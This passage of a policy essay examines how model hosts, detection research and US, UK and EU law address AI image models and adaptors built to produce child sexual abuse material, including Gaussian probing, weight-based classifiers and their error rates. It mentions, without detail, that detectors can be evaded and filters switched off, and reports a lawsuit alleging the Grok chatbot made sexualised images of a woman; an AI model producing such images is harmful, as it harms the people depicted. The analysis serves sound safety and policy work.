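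Thorn also says that leading companies and child safety advocates agree that hosts should remove any model that can produce abuse images until its developers have added safeguards. Judging models by capability addresses the danger more directly, but a strict reading of this rule would cover a great many open-weight image generators, since Creţu and colleagues found that even a model trained on filtered data can quickly learn to draw children. Hosts would need to decide how much harder a safeguard must make it to produce abuse images before they restore a model.

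### What hosts ban and what they remove

The main hosts all prohibit such material but word their rules differently. GitHub bans projects that are designed for making abuse material with AI or that encourage it, and judges each project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it. This rule clearly covers an adaptor advertised for abuse images, but probably not Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose developers built it for general use.

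Hugging Face bans all sexual material involving minors. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, users must also take steps before uploading to reduce the risk that others will use their content to make harmful material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

There is some evidence that Hugging Face acts on reports of problems. While preparing its case study, Thorn found what appeared to be a copy of the old LAION-5B dataset there and told the company, which contacted the user and later disabled access. But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site that were openly intended for making sexual images of real women, which Hugging Face's policy prohibits. A host that overlooks models whose names make their purpose obvious will probably also miss those with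 misleading descriptions.

Civitai has published more figures through Thorn. By October 2024, it said it had stopped more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse images and was removing five to ten problematic models a month. By January 2025, it had also removed 183 such models already on the site. Thorn doesn't explain how Civitai recognised the 400, though some may have been repeat uploads that its hash database caught. Civitai had not yet begun to assess new models before hosting them, and Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it still relied on users and outsiders to find harmful ones.

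These figures show that Civitai removed some models, but not what share of the harmful ones it found. Thorn also did not audit what the companies told it, according to *Safety by Design*, its first annual report on their commitments (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025).

A host can't rely on uploaders' descriptions to find the rest. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, collected the descriptions and technical records of 63,288 image adaptors on one large host. Only 21% had a detailed record of their training. Uploaders also control the descriptions, and an adaptor exchanged privately may not have one.

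### Testing an adaptor without making a picture

Making abuse images is illegal in the United States, even to test a suspicious adaptor. Suriyakumar and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Boston University and Thorn, looked for a way to test adaptors without making any. They asked whether somebody had trained a given adaptor directly on abuse images, which is a narrower question than whether a model could produce them.

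Their method, called Gaussian probing, measures how the adaptor changes the base model's internal calculations. The software attaches the adaptor to its base model and supplies random noise without a text prompt. At each step of processing the noise, it records the values inside some of the model's layers, and it never converts the result into a picture. It then averages these values over all the steps and many samples of noise to get one list of numbers for the adaptor.

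The researchers trained a simple classifier on such lists from adaptors they had already labelled as harmless, adult or made for abuse images. They then used it to sort adaptors that were not in the training data. The researchers never held the abuse adaptors, which stayed with organisations authorised to have them. The other adaptors, about 1,000, came from Civitai.

The classifier recognised every abuse adaptor for all three base models in the study. MIT's news office reported this as "100 percent accuracy" (Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*). The figure is more precisely called recall, because it leaves out the harmless adaptors that the classifier wrongly flagged.

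The result is encouraging, but the samples were small. The table shows the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence (the rate *q* at which (1 − *q*)ⁿ is 5% for *n* adaptors).

| Base model | Abuse adaptors tested | Found | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

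The evidence is therefore thinnest for the base model that Thorn says offenders use most. The calculation also assumes that the adaptors were a random sample of those in circulation. If a few people had made most of them, the classifier might have learned to recognise those people's habits rather than the content. Outsiders cannot rule this out because the researchers, for good reason, withheld the adaptors' origins.

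The researchers did check for such shortcuts with adult content. Adult adaptors on Civitai tended to change the base model more than harmless ones did, and another method, which examined the raw weights, relied partly on this difference. When the researchers evened out the size of the changes, that method's score fell from 0.92 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94. This suggests that Gaussian probing responds mainly to content, at least for adult material.

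### False alarms on a large host

The classifier also wrongly flagged 4.21% of the harmless adaptors for FLUX.1-dev as made for abuse images, and fewer than 1% of those for each of the other two base models. It flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adaptors too, but Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of these may have been trained on abuse material.

Error rates of a few percent matter on this scale. Civitai has reported that people trained hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in a single month. Suppose that a host receives 100,000 adaptors, that ten of them were made for abuse images, and that the test finds all ten. (The ten is an invented figure, and the true share is unknown.)

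| False-alarm rate | Harmless adaptors flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 4,000 | 0.25% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 50% |

A 1% false-alarm rate would be useful because the host could clear 99% of uploads and concentrate on the remaining 1,000 or so. But it could not treat their uploaders as offenders. Deleting an adaptor removes somebody's work, and reporting that person to the authorities would accuse them of a serious crime.

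Suriyakumar and colleagues call for human oversight and do not claim that their method would detect harmful models almost perfectly in real use. They tested only adaptors, so the method may not work on whole models. It also does not cover harm from combining several adaptors, none of which was trained on abuse material. They tested only one way an uploader might disguise an adaptor.

### Reading the weights directly

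Africa and colleagues propose a test that needs less computation because it does not run the model. An adaptor has to detect when its subject is relevant and then push the model's calculations in a direction that produces that subject. In the simplest case, the change to a layer is *γwa*ᵀ, where *a* is the cue the adaptor responds to, *w* is the direction of the push and *γ* is its strength. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers *w* whatever the strength or cue. Real adaptors are more complicated, so the test takes the strongest direction in each layer and gives these directions to a classifier.

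The study used no abuse material. As the closest substitute, the researchers trained 300 adaptors on computer-generated faces of children, young people or adults. The classifier distinguished the three groups with a score of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Across seven subjects, including birds and textures, Gaussian probing did slightly better, scoring 0.986 against the classifier's 0.976. Combining the two methods gave a score of at least 0.993, so a host might sensibly use both.

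The age classifier also gave uncertain predictions for adaptors unrelated to age. It made no confident mistakes on 627 of them, which rules out a false-alarm rate above about 0.5% with 95% confidence. A host with 100,000 uploads could still get nearly 500 false alarms.

Going from detecting age to detecting abuse is a much larger step. A classifier that recognises children would also flag an adaptor trained on illustrations for a children's book. A useful test has to recognise children and sexual content together, and Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee this. Each of their adaptors also had a single subject, unlike many that people share. They found two moderately effective ways to evade the test and withheld the details.

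*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, February 2026), from the University of Bristol, proposes another way to detect, without generating illegal images, whether somebody fine-tuned a model on them. It suggests combining several kinds of evidence, including the model's parameters and the path its calculations take as it turns noise into a picture. This is sensible, since someone who hides one sign may leave another. But the work is at an earlier stage than the other two methods. The paper leaves controlled experiments to future work, so there are no error rates to compare with theirs.

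### Why a flag needs review and appeal

A match with a listed model file means the host has received the same file again. The host can act on it at once if the original decision was sound. A flag from Gaussian probing is only a statistical judgement, like a classifier's score for an image, so a host that uses such a test should know its error rates for each base model and measure them again as people adopt new base models.

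Reviewing a flagged adaptor is harder than reviewing a matched image, because a hotline analyst can look at the image, but a reviewer can't lawfully generate the pictures that would settle the question about the adaptor. The host has to rely on other evidence, such as the sample pictures, the description, the training record and the uploader's other files. It could also run the second kind of test, although both tests may be wrong in the same cases. During the review, the host could withhold the adaptor from publication without deleting it or accusing anyone.

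An appeal would let the uploader supply evidence that the host lacks. Someone who had trained an adaptor on their own drawings could show them to the host, though the host would still have to judge whether these were the pictures used. If the review confirms that the adaptor was made for abuse images, the host can add its hash to a shared list so that other hosts can block identical copies without repeating the test.

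## Which laws reach files, datasets and models

Whether a host has to remove a harmful adaptor depends on what the law treats as the illegal object. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on child abuse material with images in mind, so the duties to report and remove mainly concern files. Hardly any rules deal specifically with training datasets. Britain and the European Union have passed laws about models, but only the European ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is clearly in force.

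### What a service must do about a file

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online services to report apparent abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it, but expressly does not require them to look for it. Hash matching is therefore voluntary in the United States, although services must report the apparent abuse material it finds. Searching is voluntary partly because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. If Congress ordered companies to search their users' files, a court might treat the companies as government agents and exclude the evidence.

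The duty applies to providers of communication and remote computing services, such as messaging and cloud storage. An organisation that only assembles datasets may not count as a provider. A large company usually does, but it is less clear whether the duty covers pictures it collected for training, which no user sent or stored.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, also requires the removal of intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the consent of the person shown. It protects adults as well as children. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies".

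The Act doesn't specify a technology for finding the copies. If "identical" means bit for bit, cryptographic hashes are enough to comply, but a platform that wants to help the person in the picture should use perceptual hashes. The Act depends on somebody finding the first copy and asking for its removal. A model is not an intimate image, so a request under the Act could make a host remove a model's sample pictures but probably not the model.

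Britain goes further and expects some services to search for abuse images. Since March 2025, the regulator Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023 have recommended perceptual hash matching for file-sharing services at high risk of carrying such images and for many larger services. A service may use a different method if it can show that the method meets its legal duties. The recommendation applies to content that users share publicly. A website where anyone can upload a dataset may therefore have to check the images in it, but a company that collects pictures from the web for its own use is not running that kind of service.

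A newer British law, the Crime and Policing Act, extends the use of hash lists to travellers' phones and laptops, which takedown could not reach. According to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), border officers will be able to make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse material. Software can then check the device against the police database of known images in about 15 seconds. The government acknowledges that this will miss images not yet in the database.

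The same law requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report, according to uktech.news' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). The article describes the duty as already binding, which may be premature. The law received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences* says its offences take effect in stages and many still await regulations.

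### Europe's temporary rules on private messages

In the European Union, the main dispute is about private messages. EU law protects their confidentiality, so a messaging company needs an exemption to scan them, even with a hash list. A temporary exemption existed from 2021, but in March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against a proposal to extend it (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). Most members had earlier supported a shorter and narrower extension. The exemption lapsed after 3 April.

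Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said the next day that they would keep scanning anyway, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*. They complained that the lapse had left them without legal certainty.

In July the EU restored the exemption until 3 April 2028, this time excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Scanning remains voluntary. Negotiations on a permanent law continue, but a sixth round of political talks ended on 29 September without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

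None of this directly affects a developer who scans pictures from the public web, because those pictures are not private messages. But the new exemption, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), includes safeguards that would be useful for datasets. Companies that rely on it are expected to publish how much data they processed, how many cases they found, and the number and rate of false positives for each technology. They should also have a complaints procedure for people whose innocent content they removed or reported. Amazon did not have these duties when it scanned its training data.

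### A few illegal files among billions

An abuse image in a training corpus is illegal under the ordinary law of possession, however many innocent pictures surround it. The holder's liability depends mainly on what they knew.

In the United States, the federal offence requires knowing possession, so someone who downloaded the pictures in LAION-5B in 2022, unaware that they included abuse images, has a reasonable defence. That defence is much weaker for someone who kept the pictures after the Stanford audit. Federal law also has a defence for people who promptly destroy the material or report it to the police, but only if they had fewer than three images. Anyone who downloaded most of LAION-5B, or all of NudeNet, probably had far more.

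British law similarly gives people charged with possession a defence if they had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect that it was illegal. The publicity about LAION-5B gives anyone who still has an uncleaned copy some cause for suspicion. A publisher of links is in a different position from people who download the images, since a table of web addresses contains none.

These rules give developers a reason not to scan. Once a scan finds a match, a developer can no longer say that it didn't know about any abuse images, and it has to delete the file, perhaps report it, and answer questions about where it came from. Refusing to look is also risky, because American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. But a company that never considered the problem may face less legal risk than one that investigated it and handled the results badly.

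### What the PROACTIV bill would change

An American bill is meant to remove this disincentive. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* in July 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It is not law, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting abuse material in training data. NIST would work with NCMEC and the Department of Justice, among others, and ask the public for comments. The National Science Foundation would support research into better methods. The framework would be for developers and for organisations that specialise in preparing training data, but not for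 companies that only use somebody else's model.

It would apply only to datasets created with automated crawlers or scraping tools, including web collections like LAION-5B, where the known problems are. It would not cover pictures that a company licenses from a photo agency or takes from its own users' accounts, unless somebody originally scraped them.

Companies that followed the framework would be protected from lawsuits over detecting, removing and reporting abuse material. They would lose this protection for intentional misconduct, malice, recklessness, gross negligence or involvement in producing the material. The existing duty to report to NCMEC would not change.

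In Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), the sponsors say the bill would protect companies that act in good faith from punishment for accidentally collecting abuse material, but its text seems narrower. A "cause of action" normally means a civil claim, so the bill may not protect against prosecution for possession, the risk a careful developer has most reason to fear. It also protects only the scan and what follows from it. A company that trained a model on an image its scan had missed could not clearly rely on the bill if the victim sued over the training.

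The sponsors' press release also refers only to known material, which a hash list can find, while the bill refers to any child pornography in the dataset. Finding unlisted images would also require classifiers. The bill's broader aim is better for children but much harder to meet, and NIST would have to decide how much unlisted material a company could miss and still follow the framework.

The arguments made for the bill also have weaknesses. The press release cited nearly half a million AI-related reports as evidence that generated material was spreading, although most of those reports came from Amazon's scans of training data. It also suggested that screening datasets would help stop generators from producing abuse images, although models can compose such images from other pictures. The better argument is that the bill would keep records of real children's abuse out of commercial products.

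The bill would ask companies to report regularly but does not list what a report should contain. NIST would have to ask for the source of each image to avoid more unusable reports like Amazon's.

### Models made for abuse and models capable of it

Newer laws treat the model itself as the illegal object. They disagree about whether its purpose or its capability should count.

British law defines the banned tools by their purpose. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning something made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or for helping to create them. It can be a program, a file or an online service, so the definition covers a small adaptor. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Matching sections apply to Northern Ireland and Scotland.

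The government says the new offence fills a gap, because the pictures were already illegal but the models fine-tuned to make them were not. The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a web page where the IWF found links to models imitating 128 named victims of sexual abuse. Under the offence, police could charge a person for having such a model without first finding any pictures made with it.

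The factsheet also says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". That is true of developers who release a general-purpose model, since they did not make it for abuse. But the Act does not exempt developers as a group, and one who deliberately built an abuse generator would be guilty of the offence.

The EU's amended AI Act also covers what an AI system can do. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a company may not place a system on the European market if it is intended to generate abuse material. The ban also applies if the system's design or training makes such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the company has not taken adequate technical measures to prevent it. A business that uses somebody else's system breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make such material.

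A third law, a revision of the EU's directive on child sexual abuse, would require every member state to criminalize abuse generators. It would cover designing, adapting, distributing and supplying systems built specifically for this purpose, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 22 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026).

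| Law | When a model is covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British image-generator offence | somebody made or adapted it for abuse images | passed, but the published text marks it as not yet in force |
| EU AI Act ban | it is intended for abuse images, or foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards | applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Revised EU directive | somebody built it specifically for abuse images | agreed in negotiations; member states get three years after formal adoption |

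*The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives the start date of the ban, and *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the three-year period.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows the difference between the two approaches. Its developers built it for general use, so the British offence would almost certainly not cover the original file, though it would cover an adaptor that somebody trained on it to make abuse images. The outcome of the European test would depend on what a general-purpose system can foreseeably produce and what its provider did to prevent it. A provider that released a similar system today without safeguards would have trouble defending it.

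The European rule is better suited to models that can compose abuse images without having learned from any, but it is less certain. Creţu and colleagues needed up to 12 attempts to get their harmless stand-in from a filtered model, and regulators will have to decide whether a result that appears once in 12 attempts is reproducible and whether filtering was an adequate measure. Open-weight models are a harder case because users can switch off the output filter or restore a filtered concept. Very few open-weight image generators could comply if safeguards have to keep working after such changes, but the ban will do little about the models offenders use most if safeguards only have to work at release.

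The British Act has a clearer rule for hosts. A host commits no offence by storing a user's upload if it did not know the file was an abuse generator and removes it promptly once it finds out. This resembles ordinary takedown. A match with a shared list of confirmed models would be good evidence that the host knew. A flag from Gaussian probing would be weaker evidence, because the test may produce many false alarms on a large host. The Act therefore gives hosts a reason to review flags quickly but does not require them to run the test.

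### Permission to test a model

A company can't easily judge whether its safeguards are adequate if testing them may be a crime. Britain has started to address this. The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a power for ministers to let chosen organisations possess abuse generators for purposes such as finding out what the models can do. The image-generator offence also has a general defence for people who acted to prevent or investigate crime, but a researcher would have to prove it after being charged, so permission in advance is much more useful.

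The United States had no federal protection for this kind of testing in September 2025, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Arkansas had an exception for testing in its law, but a state exception doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecution. A machine learning engineer at Thorn told Mithani that the organisation would do more testing itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

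Pfefferkorn would prefer Congress to pass a narrow exemption. The Department of Justice could act faster by promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though this would be slow and leave out most researchers.

One objection to an exemption is that an offender might pose as a tester. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the exemption to a company's employees and contractors. This would reduce the risk but exclude independent auditors, who are the most likely to publish bad results. The British approach of authorising organisations could include them. Another objection, which Pfefferkorn has heard in Congress, is that an exemption would help big technology companies when they ought to be punished. This is a poor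 reason to keep the present rule, because offenders test the same models without worrying about the law.

### Orders to delete a model, and lawsuits

American regulators have sometimes made companies delete models because of the data used to build them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage app that had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

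Neither case involved abuse material, but the reasoning could extend to it. Under that reasoning, a company should not keep a product made from data it had no right to hold. Such an order requires no evidence that the model memorised a picture or can produce a similar one, so it avoids the problems of proof that make unlearning hard to verify. It is the closest thing in existing law to Thorn's demand that hosts remove models trained on abuse images.

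Destroying a general-purpose model would still be a severe remedy. In the FTC's cases, the unlawfully held data was central to what the company had built, whereas LAION removed only about one link in 2.6 million. A regulator might reasonably order a company to delete the files and exclude them from its next model, and order a model destroyed only if the company had known about the images or had refused to check. An order also binds only the company that receives it. The FTC could have ordered Runway to delete Stable Diffusion 1.5, but copies would have remained on other people's computers.

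Private lawsuits can focus on what a model produced. In January 2026 a woman sued Elon Musk's company xAI in New York, alleging that its chatbot Grok had made sexualised pictures of her at other users' request, including one based on a photograph of her at 14. She claims that Grok was unsafe as designed, so she doesn't need to show that any picture of her was in the training data. For people harmed by generated images, this kind of claim is more promising than one about a file in a dataset.

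### Do a model's weights contain copies?

If a model's weights contain copies of its training images, a duty to delete one of those images might extend to the model. Two courts considered a version of this question in copyright cases in November 2025 and reached different answers.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had to decide whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that importing the finished model was unlawful. The judge held that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but only if it had at some point contained a copy. Training had changed Stable Diffusion's weights without storing the photographs in them, so this claim failed. Getty won a limited victory over its trademarks,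 which had appeared as watermarks in some generated pictures.

A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich considered the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though they existed only as values spread across the weights. It also held that the European exception for text and data mining did not allow this reproduction.

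Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from the evidence. The Munich court had texts that the model had reproduced, while the London judge was considering an image generator that, on the evidence, did not store the works. Both conclusions fit the research on memorisation, which has found that models keep some training items but not most. The courts also took different views of the law. A judge who followed the Munich reasoning could find that Stable Diffusion contains copies of the particular pictures researchers have recovered from it, but it is less clear that the London judge would have agreed. Neither judgment was final when issued, and Getty later obtained permission to appeal.

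These rulings are relevant to abuse material because they are among the first in which judges have had to decide what a model's weights contain. A victim whose picture a model had memorised could use the Munich reasoning to argue that the company still holds the picture, while the London reasoning would support the company.

Laws on child sexual abuse material have their own definitions of an image, and in both America and Britain these include stored data that can be converted into one. Lawmakers had ordinary image files in mind, but a picture memorised by a model might also qualify. The definition can hardly cover every model that can make a new abuse image, or most open-weight image generators would already be illegal to possess. The British government evidently doesn't read it that broadly, since it created a new offence on the basis that models fine-tuned to make such images were lawful.

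Copyright law and the law on abuse images also protect different things. A copyright owner can license a photograph, and exceptions permit some copying without a licence, but nobody can license an abuse image, and the exceptions are far narrower. Proof is also harder with abuse images, because a victim's lawyer in the United States could not lawfully ask a model for one and show the court the result, as GEMA could with a chatbot and lyrics.

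### Binding duties or voluntary standards?

In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls for compulsory testing before an AI system goes on the market, pointing out that "permitting testing is not the same as requiring it". It also wants datasets checked against its hash list and an EU regulator with the power to act against developers who do not comply.

The record of voluntary action supports the IWF. Several large developers say they scan their training data, but outsiders can't check how well they do it, and the developers least interested in scanning are the least likely to volunteer. If every developer had to scan, no company would stand out for having scanned its data, as Amazon did.

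The case for voluntary standards is strongest where the methods are still poor. Nobody knows how much unlisted material a classifier should be able to find in a corpus of billions of items, and a law that set a number now might soon be out of date. NIST could revise a framework much faster than Congress could amend a law. Small dataset builders may not be able to get the hash lists. A badly designed duty could make companies report every doubtful match to avoid a penalty, which would overwhelm NCMEC with more reports like Amazon's.

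The usual privacy objection to compulsory scanning is much weaker for training data copied from the public web. The American debate over the Fourth Amendment and the European debate over private chats concern companies searching what users store or send to each other. A developer who has copied pictures from the public web has already processed them all by computer, so comparing their hashes with a list reveals almost nothing more about anyone unless there is a match.

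A duty to compare training images with hash lists therefore seems justified, at least for large developers who can get the lists. It would cost them little and remove very few images by mistake. It should allow a looser matching threshold for deleting images than for reporting them, and require companies to publish their error rates, as the EU expects of messaging services.

A duty to show that a model can't produce abuse images is currently harder to justify. The EU has in effect introduced such a duty, though the words "reasonably foreseeable" and "adequate" soften it. EU regulators will have to work out what companies can realistically prove. In the United States, Congress would first have to legalize the necessary tests.
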